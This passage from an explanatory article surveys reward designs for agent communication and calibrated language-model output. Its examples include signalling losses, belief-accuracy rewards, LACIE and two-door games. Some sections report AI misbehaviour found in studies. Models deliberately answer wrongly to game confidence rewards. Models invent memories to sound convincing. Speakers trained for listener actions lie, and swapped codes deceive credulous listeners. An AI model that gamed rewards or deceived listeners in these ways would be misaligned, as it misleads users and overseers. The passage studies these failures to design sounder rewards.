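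Their other reason is more convincing. For a speaker to gradually change the symbol it favours in some situation, the old favourite and the new one must at some point be equally likely. Neither can then have a probability above a half, so the entropy is at least 1 bit. If training holds the entropy below that, the speaker can't change its code gradually. Suppose a speaker sends x in state A and y in state B, but the listener has begun to read the symbols the other way round. To swap them, the speaker must pass through a point where it uses the symbols in the same proportions in both states. The mutual information falls from 1 bit to zero before it recovers, and the loss penalises the swap until that point.

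Eccles and colleagues therefore set a target for the remaining entropy rather than pushing it to zero. Training minimises

L = −H(m) + λ (H(m | x) − H_target)²

where λ is a weight, which they set to 3. They typically used a target of about half the maximum possible entropy. In one of their tasks the speaker had five symbols and the target came to about 1.15 bits, just above the 1 bit needed to change favourites. The speaker could therefore revise its code without leaving the target.

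The target also replaces the usual entropy bonus, which Eccles and colleagues switched off for messages when they used the signalling loss. A speaker with spare symbols can vary its messages randomly in each situation without conveying less information. With 20 symbols for ten digits, for example, it can keep two interchangeable symbols for each digit and choose between them at random.

### A loss for responsive listeners

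The listening loss compares the listener's action probabilities with what they would be if it had received no messages. The second set has to be estimated, because the listener always receives messages. Eccles and colleagues run the listener's own network a second time on the same episode, with zeros in place of the messages, and train this second output to predict the first. Since the second run has no access to the messages, the best it can do is predict the listener's average action probabilities across them. This training also avoids the problem Lowe and colleagues warn about, because the network has been trained with zeros as input.

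The program uses this prediction error to adjust only the message-free output. Otherwise the listener could reduce the error by ignoring the messages, which would make its real behaviour easier to predict.

The loss then rewards distance between the two sets of probabilities:

L = − Σₐ | p(a | with messages) − p(a | without messages) |

Eccles and colleagues found that training was more stable with this simpler distance than with KL divergence, which would be the natural choice here. In the apple example, the listener walks to the patch with probability 0.8 after x, 0.2 after y and 0.35 on average. The distance is |0.8 − 0.35| + |0.2 − 0.65| = 0.9 after x and 0.3 after y, which averages to 0.45. If the listener always followed the messages, the average would be 0.75.

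The loss brought no improvement when Eccles and colleagues removed only the latest message instead of all the past messages. A listener with a memory may already have received the same report several times, so the latest repetition adds little.

The listening loss resembles the influence reward, but it trains the listener rather than the speaker. Once the listener reacts to messages, the speaker's choice of symbol starts to affect the task reward. The signalling loss, in turn, gives the listener messages worth learning to read. Each loss is meant to give one agent a reason to start communicating while the other is still doing nothing useful.

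### The digit test

In the first test, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees the symbol and a second digit, and must give the sum of the two digits. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Without communication, the listener can only guess the speaker's digit, so it is right about a tenth of the time.

Eccles and colleagues ran each setting 50 times and counted a run as good if its final reward was above 0.2. The share of good runs was zero with no extra objective, 88 per cent with the listening loss, 98 per cent with the signalling loss, and 100 per cent with both. Good runs usually ended close to perfect, with average rewards between 0.92 and 0.99.

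The researchers also checked whether the losses worked in the way they intended. During training, they repeatedly calculated how much reward the listener could gain by best using the current speaker's messages, and how much the speaker could gain by choosing the best messages for the current listener. The listener's possible gain rose first with the signalling loss, while the speaker's rose first with the listening loss. Without either loss, both stayed low throughout. This is good evidence that each loss helps by giving the other agent something to learn from.

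One reviewer of the paper by Eccles and colleagues suspected that the plain agents did badly because nobody had tried hard to make them work. The researchers did try a range of entropy bonuses for these agents, but none led to better results than not communicating. The search was small, so this result shows that it is hard to start communicating in this setup but doesn't show that it is impossible.

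### Why the influence reward failed on digits

The influence reward also produced no good runs in 50, even after Eccles and colleagues had tried weights from 0.01 to 10. The speaker never seemed to gain influence over the listener. The researchers think this is because, when the listener is fixed, the most influential way to send messages is unrelated to what the speaker sees.

Suppose the listener answers differently after symbol 3 and symbol 7. A speaker can get the full influence reward by tossing a coin to choose between them, without looking at its digit. A speaker that used 3 for low digits and 7 for high ones would get the same reward. Since the influence reward doesn't favour the informative speaker, it gives the listener no better messages to learn from, and the listener has no reason to begin reacting. The signalling loss distinguishes between the two speakers, because a coin toss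 has no mutual information with the digit.

This explains what the influence reward lacks, but it doesn't fully explain when that reward fails. The best speakers in *Cleanup* trained on influence alone, and their reward didn't tie their symbols to what they saw either. The two tasks differ in many ways, including the number of agents and the length of an episode, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

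### Treasure Hunt

The second test takes place in a small maze with four vertical tunnels, one of which has treasure at the bottom. One agent can find the treasure quickly by moving along beneath the tunnels but can't reach it. The other can collect it but must go down the tunnels to look for it. Both agents earn a reward of 1 each time the second agent collects the treasure, which then reappears at the bottom of a random tunnel. Each agent can send one of five symbols at every step.

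A good run here is one that scores above 13, the highest final reward in 50 runs without a channel.

| Extra objective | Digits: good runs | Treasure Hunt: good runs | Treasure Hunt: average reward, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.5 |
| Influence reward | 0% | No significant gain in reward | No significant gain |
| Listening loss | 88% | 64% | 13.9 |
| Signalling loss | 98% | 84% | 14.2 |
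| Both losses | 100% | 94% | 15.1 |

The losses mainly made communication more likely to appear. They affected how often good runs occurred much more than the average reward within those runs, which was 14.7 with no extra objective and 15.4 with both losses.

Even with both losses, agents often learned a poor code. In the typical run, the agent that could see the treasure watched the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the other three. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that the losses help agents find a useful code but don't ensure that they find the best one.

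They also tested whether the partner responded to the messages. Partway through an episode, they replaced every message with the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In the typical run, the partner then reached that tunnel after about 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were unchanged. This intervention, of the kind Lowe and colleagues recommend, shows that the symbols changed where the partner went.

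### What the losses leave out

The signalling loss rewards any consistent code, even one the listener misreads, and it can favour useless facts over useful ones. Suppose the speaker in the apple example has two symbols and can also see whether the sky is cloudy, which it is half the time, independently of the apples. Reporting apples, which are there a quarter of the time, conveys 0.81 bits, while reporting clouds conveys 1 bit. The signalling loss on its own therefore rewards reporting clouds more, even though this doesn't help the listener. Task reward can correct this, but only after the listener has begun to use reports about apples.

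The listening loss rewards the listener for reacting, whether or not the reaction makes sense. In the apple example, a listener that does the reverse of what an honest speaker recommends also scores 0.75, while its task reward falls to −0.75. Eccles and colleagues say that most ways of tying actions to messages harm task performance, particularly before the speaker has a good code. A reviewer of their paper noted that an agent that doesn't change its behaviour after a message isn't necessarily a poor listener, because the message may confirm what it was already going to do. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and proposes stricter definitions.

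The listening loss also makes the listener less free to ignore bad messages, a protection the influence reward relies on. If the speaker reports apples in 80 per cent of the cases where the patch is empty, following the reports lowers the listener's task reward by 0.1 on average, so a listener trained only on the task would stop following them. A listening loss with a weight of 0.25 would add about 0.13 for following them, enough to keep the listener walking to empty patches.

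Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that outside fully cooperative tasks, signalling and listening can both harm an agent by making it easier to exploit. They reply that the losses mainly serve to get agents to start using the channel, so the problem may be smaller than it looks. Their settings support this to some extent. In the digit test the listening loss had a weight of only 0.01, which in the apple example would add about 0.005 for following the bad reports, far less than the 0.1 lost by doing so. A designer could also reduce the weight to zero once the agents were communicating. But both of their tests were fully cooperative, so they didn't test this reply on tasks where agents might exploit each other.

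### Later versions and replacements

Villanger and Bojesen (2023), in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, kept the signalling loss and measured how well speakers do with it when they get no task reward. In their game, one agent knows a hidden sequence of three letters and sends messages to help another agent guess it. The best possible score is 1, and the score without communication is about 0.11. With discrete symbols, speakers trained only on the signalling loss reached 0.55, those trained only on task reward reached 0.69, and those trained on both reached 0.78. So a speaker can be quite useful without being rewarded for helping, because the listener learns to read whatever consistent code it gets. With task reward, the speaker also learns which facts to send first, which Villanger and Bojesen think matters most when one message can't hold everything.

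They also adapted the loss to messages made of real numbers. This version pushes apart any two messages in a batch that are closer than a set distance, instead of estimating entropies. With these messages, the signalling loss alone scored 0.80, task reward alone scored 0.78, and the two combined scored 0.90.

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) argue that these losses need a lot of tuning for each task and have limited effect. They instead train each speaker to compress what it sees into a message from which a decoder network can reconstruct the observation. The speaker gets no task reward for its messages. The table compares the methods over ten seeds on three tasks: telling a partner what is in a picture, opening two doors in the right order, and reaching a goal in a maze.

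| Method | Pictures: reward | Doors: reward | Maze: steps taken (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Task reward only | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Task reward with both losses | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Reconstruction | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

The two losses helped a lot with the doors and much less elsewhere, while reconstruction did better on all three tasks. Reconstruction still trains for positive signalling, since the decoder can't recover an observation from a message that doesn't depend on it. It also has the same weakness, as Lin and colleagues say that their agents share what they see indiscriminately, so the method may fail when a speaker needs to choose what to share. When they added reinforcement learning on the task to the speaker's training, results got worse in two tasks and stayed about the same in the maze, although task reward had helped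 in the sequence game.

Because reconstruction doesn't depend on task reward, it can also train a speaker that gains nothing from being understood. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025) tested this in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with two agents. Each earned its own reward for naming a state that only one of them could see, so the informed agent didn't benefit from its partner's success. When the agents chose messages to increase their own reward, they did no better than agents without a channel. When each agent instead learned to reconstruct its own observation from everyone's messages, the pair scored about as well as agents that could both see the state. The method also penalises a speaker for becoming too predictable in a given situation, which has a similar effect to the target entropy.

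Performance fell when Yoshida and Taniguchi replaced the messages with random ones, which suggests that the listeners were using the original messages. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026) extends the approach by giving each agent a learned model of how its world changes and basing messages on both that model's memory and what the agent currently sees.

All of these methods leave the listener to work out what the messages mean. In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (Bhatt and Buro, 2021), the speaker calculates what a Bayesian listener would conclude from each possible message, then sends the one that would lead the listener to assign the highest probability to the true state.

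Suppose a speaker sends x 70 per cent of the time in state A and 60 per cent of the time in state B, and otherwise sends y. If the states are equally likely, a Bayesian listener would give state A a probability of 0.54 after x and state B a probability of 0.57 after y. The speaker chooses whichever message would lead this listener to give the true state the higher probability, so it now always sends x in state A and y in state B, and the message identifies the state perfectly. In simple signalling games, agents using this rule found the best policy in nearly every run, although the actual listener learned by trial and error and did no Bayesian calculation.

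## How can a speaker be rewarded for what the listener correctly believes?

A belief-accuracy reward scores the belief the actual listener ends up with, so unlike Bhatt and Buro's method, it doesn't need to assume that listeners are Bayesian.

### The reward and its two parts

Let q(s) be the probability that the listener gives to state s before the message, and q(s | m) the probability it gives after message m. When the true state is s, the speaker earns

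r = log₂ q(s | m) − log₂ q(s)

The speaker's reward is 1 bit for doubling the probability the listener assigns to the true state, zero for leaving it unchanged, and negative for lowering it.

The second logarithm doesn't affect which message is best, since the speaker can't change what the listener believed beforehand. It only stops the speaker from getting credit for what the listener already knew. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proposed paying forecasters by the same formula. Each person who changes a shared forecast receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the previous one. When many people contribute, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts. Similarly, a speaker can't increase its total reward by spreading one report over ten messages.

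In the apple example, suppose the listener knows that the patch has apples a quarter of the time but is still learning the honest speaker's code, so it gives apples a probability of 0.7 after x and 0.1 after y. When there are apples, the speaker sends x, which raises the listener's probability of apples from 0.25 to 0.7 and earns the speaker log₂(0.7/0.25), or about 1.49 bits. When there are none, the speaker sends y, which raises the probability of an empty patch from 0.75 to 0.9 and earns 0.26 bits. The average is 0.57 bits. If the speaker sends x for an empty patch, the probability of an empty patch falls from 0.75 to 0.3 and the speaker loses 1.32 bits. Under the influence reward, that false report would earn as much as a true one.

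To see what the average depends on, let p(s) be how often each state really occurs and p(s | m) the correct posterior, which is the probability a Bayesian listener would give after m. Assume that the listener's starting belief is correct, so q(s) = p(s). Then

r = log₂ [ p(s | m) / p(s) ] − log₂ [ p(s | m) / q(s | m) ]

because the two p(s | m) terms cancel. Averaged over states and messages, the first logarithm is the mutual information between state and message. The second is the average KL divergence from the correct posterior to the listener's actual belief:

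E[r] = I(S; M) − E[ KL( p(· | m) ‖ q(· | m) ) ]

The mutual information measures how much information the messages carry, and it depends only on the speaker's policy. The KL divergence measures how badly the listener misunderstands them. In the example, the messages carry 0.81 bits and misunderstanding subtracts 0.24, leaving an expected reward of 0.57. If the listener read the code backwards, with 0.1 after x and 0.7 after y, the messages would still carry 0.81 bits, but misunderstanding would subtract 2.13, giving the speaker an average reward of −1.32 bits. Since KL divergence is never negative, the expected reward can't exceed the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information only if the listener interprets every message correctly.

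If the listener's starting belief is wrong, the formula gains a third term, the KL divergence from the true frequencies to that belief. Suppose the listener starts out believing that there is a 50 per cent chance of apples. A speaker that always sends the same message, "the patch is usually empty", could correct that belief to 25 per cent and earn 0.19 bits, even though the message doesn't indicate whether today's patch has apples. A speaker can therefore earn a belief-accuracy reward for conveying general knowledge as well as for reporting what is in the current patch.

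### When the code is clear but the listener can't read it

In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) derived essentially the same split for games in which the listener has to reconstruct an object that only the speaker can see. Both agents train to raise the log probability that the listener gives to the true object. Their loss is the sum of an information loss and a co-adaptation loss. The information loss, H(S | M), is the uncertainty that a perfect listener would still have, and the co-adaptation loss is the KL divergence above. Since H(S | M) equals H(S) − I(S; M), and the speaker can't change H(S), minimising this sum is the same as maximising the belief-accuracy reward.

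Only the speaker can reduce the information loss. The listener can reduce the co-adaptation loss by learning the code, and the speaker can reduce it by switching to a code the listener already reads well.

To measure the two losses, Rita and colleagues froze both agents after training and taught a new listener the speaker's code from scratch. They used the new listener's remaining uncertainty as an estimate of the information loss, and the original listener's extra error as the co-adaptation loss. The objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, and the agents trained on 4,000 of the million possible combinations. The information loss soon fell almost to zero, even for objects the agents had never seen. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, which means the speaker was giving new objects distinct messages that the original listener couldn't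 interpret.

The listener's overfitting also made the speaker's code worse, because the speaker was adapting to a listener that had memorised the training set. When the researchers restarted the listener after each change in the speaker and stopped its training before it could overfit, the average score on new objects rose from 0.58 to 0.95. They measured both scores with a freshly trained listener, so the improvement was in the code itself. Removing the co-adaptation loss from the speaker's training, which left only mutual information, lowered accuracy on new objects by about 15 points. This is some evidence for rewarding a speaker for being understood as well as for sending distinct messages.

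In games like these, the belief-accuracy reward is the task reward, because naming the state is the task. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), for example, trains a speaker to describe colours and rewards it with the log probability that the listener assigns to the correct colour. The belief-accuracy reward becomes an auxiliary objective when the task is something else, such as winning a vote.

### Why the logarithm matters

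Sarkar and colleagues' reward uses the change in the probability the listener gives to the truth, without taking the logarithm. Both versions of the reward rise when that probability rises, but they can favour different behaviour when the speaker is unsure.

Suppose a speaker is 60 per cent sure that the first of two suspects is guilty, and can make a credulous listener adopt any probability. If the listener gives the first suspect probability q, the expected linear score is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which keeps rising until the listener is certain that the first suspect is guilty. The expected log score, 0.6 log₂ q + 0.4 log₂(1 − q), is highest when q is 0.6.

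| Listener's probability for the first suspect | Expected linear score | Expected log score (bits) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.97 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | −1.42 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −∞ | −0.40 |

The Brier score in the last column is minus the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting what it believes. The log and Brier scores are proper, but the linear score isn't. With three or more possible states, the log score is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the true state. The log score is therefore convenient for training, because the designer needs only one number from the listener.

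The linear score does less damage when the listener is Bayesian. If a speaker says "certainly" whenever it is 60 per cent sure, this listener learns that "certainly" means 60 per cent, and the speaker gains nothing by overstating. The expected linear score is then the average of the squared posterior probabilities, summed over states. More information never lowers this score, so the linear reward favours informing the listener. If the listener can't correct for exaggeration, the linear reward favours exaggerating.

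The log score also has a drawback, because a single listener who has ruled out the truth makes the penalty infinite. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that proper scores share the same best answer but can give a model different signals while it learns from limited data. *SanSi* (2026) repairs the linear score instead. It rewards a model for a correct answer minus the probability the model gave its chosen answer, which on average pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score.

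A proper score can't give a speaker knowledge it lacks. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, divides a forecaster's shortfall into information it failed to gather and errors in turning what it gathered into probabilities. A speaker can have both problems before the listener reads anything.

### Rewarding text for the forecasts it supports

Two methods from 2024 applied this kind of reward to language models. In the first, Band, Li and colleagues (*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, 2024) trained a model to write paragraphs from which a reader could make well-calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 40 per cent of the answers given a 40 per cent probability are right.

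They started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model that rarely expressed doubt. For each topic they sampled many paragraphs from it and had another language model merge them into one, which gave a degree of confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared in the samples. If 90 per cent of the samples named the same band, the merged paragraph would express about 90 per cent confidence in that answer. Training Llama on these paragraphs taught it to use phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance".

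Band and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to adjust those phrases. They turned a trivia question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph on the topic. The model wrote the paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer the original question. One network listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and another gave each of them a probability. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, with penalties if the reader's probabilities didn't add up to 1 or the model moved too far from its starting point. The reward left out what the reader believed beforehand, but this omission doesn't change which paragraph is best.

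The main comparison was with a model trained on the same questions but rewarded for whether its paragraph gave the correct answer. Readers of the new model's paragraphs had much lower calibration error, and their best guesses were right at least as often. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The new model also did better on both measures after reinforcement learning than before it. This is the cleaner test because the comparison model had started from different training.

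Low calibration error doesn't prove that readers learned much. If every answer got the same probability, equal to the overall share of correct answers, calibration would be perfect but readers couldn't tell which answers to trust. Band and colleagues therefore checked that the forecasts covered a wide range, and found that accuracy rose with confidence across that range.

They also asked for biographies of 500 people, a task the model hadn't trained on, and checked the claims one at a time. The model was again better calibrated and more accurate than the models that didn't express confidence. The gain in accuracy probably came partly from the model making more claims that were true but imprecise. In its biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer, it expressed 75 per cent confidence that he had been a chief designer for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren" and uncertainty about whether he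 was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so a reader who trusted the hedge would still have believed something false.

### Training on what a listener accepts

The second method, from *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), needs only a yes or no from the listener. A speaker model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A listener model then estimated how likely it was to accept each answer, and an answer counted as accepted if that probability was above 0.66, the median. The researchers removed the answer from the text so that the listener would judge how confident the response sounded rather than use its own knowledge.

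They ranked the possible results as follows:

- A correct answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects are equally good.
- A correct answer that the listener rejects is worse.
- A wrong answer that the listener accepts is worst of all.

This gave about 14,000 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response to the same question. The speaker trained on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the better response in each pair.

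The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 new questions. The second column gives the chance that the listener finds a random correct answer more believable than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Telling right from wrong | Share of accepted answers that were correct | Share of correct answers accepted | Questions not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
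| None | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1% |
| Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 9% |
| LACIE | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25% |

Rewarding correctness alone did little to help the listener tell good answers from bad. The model trained with LACIE declined to answer a quarter of the questions, although none of its training examples contained a refusal. Most of these refusals were sensible, since the untrained model was much less accurate on the same questions. Results were similar for larger models, and with Llama3-70B the figure in the second column rose from 0.53 to 0.80.

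The researchers then showed people answers from the Mistral models as a teammate's suggestions in a trivia game. After excluding questions whose answers people already knew, they had 79 answers from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one. People accepted 32 wrong answers from the untrained model and 17 from the trained one, but accepted about as many correct answers from each (31 and 30). The test was small, with only five people, but it is direct evidence that a reward computed from a simulated listener can help real listeners.

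On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share of answers judged truthful rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 after training on correctness alone. The answers' informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

LACIE is further from the belief-accuracy formula than Band and colleagues' method. Its ranking treats a response that leaves the listener 67 per cent sure the same as one that leaves it 99 per cent sure, so it doesn't favour the correct probability. The ranking also checks only the final answer. Untrained models often made their answers more convincing by inventing memories, such as having seen a film in the theatre, and an invented memory would count in a response's favour if it got a correct answer accepted. The trained model also learned to sound confident. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor.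 Duh." and answered December with 100 per cent confidence.

### Scoring the speaker's own confidence

Much of the work since then scores the confidence a model states in its own answer. This confidence equals the listener's belief if the listener accepts the stated number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a model 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty, such as the Brier score's squared error, for stating the wrong confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach to several possible answers at once. *LoVeC* (2025), a method for longer texts, has the model attach a confidence score to each sentence.

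This change creates a new way to cheat. A model answering a trivia question can decide whether its own answer is correct, even though it can't change what the correct answer is. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may then do best by deliberately answering wrongly and saying that it is almost certainly wrong. With the log score alone, a model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer and says so has an expected score of −0.97 bits, while a model that makes a deliberate mistake and states a confidence near zero scores almost 0.

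A bonus of 1 for correct answers doesn't always remove the problem. If the log score uses natural logarithms, the honest answer earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, slightly less than the 0 earned by a deliberate mistake. With the Brier penalty, a model that is right with probability p and says so earns p² on average, or 0.36 here, while the mistake still earns 0. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with the unsafe rewards learned to give up on some questions in this way, while those trained with the safe rewards resisted it. LACIE's ranking has the same weakness in principle, because it ranks a rejected wrong answer equal to an accepted correct one, though its models' accuracy on the questions they chose to answer stayed about the same.

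Stated confidence also leaves out how people interpret words. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat a word such as "probably" as a spread of probabilities because readers interpret it differently. They rewrite a model's finished text to match its calibrated confidence, and report that this improved calibration by up to 58 per cent on familiar kinds of question.

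### True beliefs or good actions

A listener usually wants information in order to act, so a designer might prefer to reward the speaker for what the listener does. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) used simulations to show how such a reward can favour false messages even when the speaker only wants to help.

In their game, a listener chooses among objects of different colours and shapes. Each object is worth its colour's value plus its shape's value, and only the speaker knows these values. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, and a circle adds 1. The speaker can send one message giving a value for one feature, and the listener takes it literally.

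Suppose a listener that sometimes makes mistakes has to choose among three objects, and the best one is the only circle. If the speaker truthfully says that circles are worth 1, the listener picks the circle 91 per cent of the time. If the speaker says they are worth 2, it picks the circle 99.5 per cent of the time. The exaggeration helps with this choice but leaves the listener with a false belief about circles that it may carry into its next choice.

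Sumers and colleagues compared three kinds of speaker. The first maximises the log probability that the listener gives to the true values, which is the belief-accuracy reward without the starting belief. The second maximises the chance that the listener picks the best object, and the third maximises the expected value of the listener's pick. The second and third plan either for the three objects in front of the listener or for all nine in the game.

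| The speaker aims for | Objects it plans for | True messages | Average value of the choice, same three objects | Average value, any three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | Not applicable | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The best object | Three | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| A valuable choice | Three | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| The best object | Nine | 44% | Not measured | 0.75 |
| A valuable choice | Nine | 53% | Not measured | 0.95 |

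Speakers that planned for the immediate choice lied roughly two-thirds of the time. They more than doubled the value of that choice, but their listeners did slightly worse with other objects than the belief speaker's listeners did. Planning for all nine objects made speakers more truthful and more useful. When Sumers and colleagues also made speakers choose messages without randomness, the speaker that aimed for a valuable choice among all nine objects always told the truth, and its listener averaged 1.28.

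The belief speaker never lied, since a literal listener that believes a false value assigns zero probability to the true state. But it wasn't very helpful, because each true message removes the same amount of uncertainty. It was as likely to report that red is worth 0, which wouldn't change what the listener does, as that green is worth 2. Sumers and colleagues found that all three speakers behave identically in the usual emergent communication game, where only one action earns a reward and that action identifies the state. Experiments with such games therefore can't distinguish between these aims.

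Band and colleagues chose beliefs over actions partly because it is hard to find out how a reader's later decisions turned out. The choice also has a theoretical basis, since a reader with the correct probabilities can choose well whatever is at stake, while a message designed for one decision may be wrong for another.

### What the reward requires

Games and trivia sets supply the true state that the designer needs during training. For forecasts, the designer can wait until the outcome is known, as in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which then scores the model's stated probability with the Brier score. A single outcome is noisy evidence about a probability, since an event with a 70 per cent chance still fails to happen three times in ten. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding one outcome may teach a model to write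 reasoning that explains the result, rather than reasoning that the evidence supported when the forecast was made.

The designer also needs a way to measure the listener's belief. A small network's output probabilities show it directly, but asking people is slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained with simulated listeners and used people only for the final test. Any difference between the simulated listener and the real one introduces an error into the reward that a speaker may learn to exploit. Checking whether the listener gives the right answer is easier. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) has a speaker summarise a passage for a listener model, and rewards the speaker according to how closely the listener's answer to a question matches the correct one. The listener doesn't learn during training, so the pair can't develop a private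 code. But an answer shows only what the listener thinks most likely, not how sure it is.

Finally, someone has to choose which questions to score, and this choice can determine whether a speaker is rewarded or penalised for the same sentence. The car owner, for example, mentions the March inspection but not the engine failure in June. If the buyer was 80 per cent sure that the car had passed its inspection and is now certain, the owner earns 0.32 bits on that question. But if the buyer is credulous and also lowers its probability of engine trouble from 50 per cent to 20, the owner loses 1.32 bits when scored on the engine.

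## When do these rewards agree, and when do they differ?

A game with two doors is small enough that we can calculate every reward exactly. A prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. The speaker knows which door it is behind and says "left" or "right". The listener then opens the door it thinks is more likely to hide the prize.

Four speakers each talk to a credulous listener and a Bayesian listener. The truthful speaker names the door with the prize, and the swapped speaker always names the other door. The coin-flipping speaker picks a word at random, and the last speaker always says "left". The credulous listener assigns 90 per cent probability to whichever door the speaker names. The Bayesian listener knows how the speaker chooses words and updates correctly.

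### The credulous listener

The table gives long-run averages calculated from the formulas for each reward. The information column shows the mutual information between door and word, which a positive signalling loss is based on.

| Speaker | Information about the prize | Influence on the choice of door | Belief-accuracy gain | Average shift toward "left" | Listener finds the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
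| Truthful | 1 bit | 1 bit | +0.85 bits | 0 | 100% |
| Swapped | 1 bit | 1 bit | −2.32 bits | 0 | 0% |
| Coin-flipping | 0 | 1 bit | −0.74 bits | 0 | 50% |
| Always "left" | 0 | 0 | −0.74 bits | +0.40 | 50% |

The listener always opens the door the speaker names. The first three speakers say each word half the time, so the listener's average choice is 50–50, and the KL divergence from its actual choice, which is certain, to this average is 1 bit. The speaker that always says "left" has zero influence, because the listener's average choice is the same as its actual choice. This zero depends on weighting each counterfactual message by how often the speaker would send it, as Jaques and colleagues do. If the program drew the counterfactual words uniformly, this speaker would also earn 1 bit, because it could have changed the listener's choice by saying "right".

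The swapped speaker gets the maximum score for both information and influence, although its listener never finds the prize, because relabelling the words one-to-one changes neither score. With ten doors and ten words, 3,628,800 codes identify the door perfectly, and a signalling loss scores them all equally. A listener that takes the words literally would always find the prize under only one of these codes.

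With a credulous listener, random messages earn as much influence reward as true ones, as they could in the digit test. If the prize were behind the left door 80 per cent of the time, random messages would earn more. A truthful speaker would say "left" 80 per cent of the time and average 0.72 bits of influence, while a speaker who flipped a coin would still average 1 bit.

Only the belief-accuracy reward penalises the misreading. Naming the right door raises the listener's probability for the truth from 0.5 to 0.9 and earns the speaker 0.85 bits, while naming the wrong one lowers it to 0.1 and loses the speaker 2.32 bits. A speaker that names the right door less than about 73 per cent of the time therefore loses on average, and would do better to stay silent if silence left the listener at 50–50. The listener's 90 per cent would be right for a speaker that is truthful nine times in ten, but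 the listener mistakenly trusts every speaker that much.

The average shift toward "left" depends only on how often the speaker says "left", regardless of where the prize is. A speaker rewarded for shifting belief toward the left door should therefore say "left" every time. If the designer instead assigned the speaker a random door each round, the speaker could name that door and gain 0.40 every time. Anyone who didn't know the assignments couldn't distinguish this speaker from the coin-flipping speaker.

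### The Bayesian listener

| Speaker | Information about the prize | Influence on the choice of door | Belief-accuracy gain | Average shift toward "left" | Listener finds the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 100% |
| Swapped | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 100% |
| Coin-flipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Always "left" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

This listener treats a consistent swap as another code, so when it hears "left" it opens the right-hand door and finds the prize. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, proves a general version of this for cheap talk. If the messages in any equilibrium are relabeled and the listener reinterprets them to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same outcomes. Sobel defines a lie by the accepted meaning of the words, and deception by whether the message leaves the listener further from the truth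 than another available message would. By these definitions, the speaker who swaps the words lies to both listeners in every round but deceives only the credulous one.

The Bayesian listener learns nothing from the coin-flipping speaker, so its belief stays at 50–50 and it is indifferent between the doors. Influence is zero in that row because the table assumes the listener breaks ties the same way whatever it hears. If it instead opened whichever door the speaker named, it would do no worse, and the speaker would earn 1 bit of influence. If the prize were slightly more often behind one door, the listener would do better by ignoring the speaker and always opening that door.

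The belief-accuracy gain equals the information for every possible speaker, not just these four, because a Bayesian listener with a correct starting belief never misinterprets a message. Rita and colleagues make this point about their reconstruction games, stating that if the listener is optimal throughout training, the speaker only has to build an unambiguous code.

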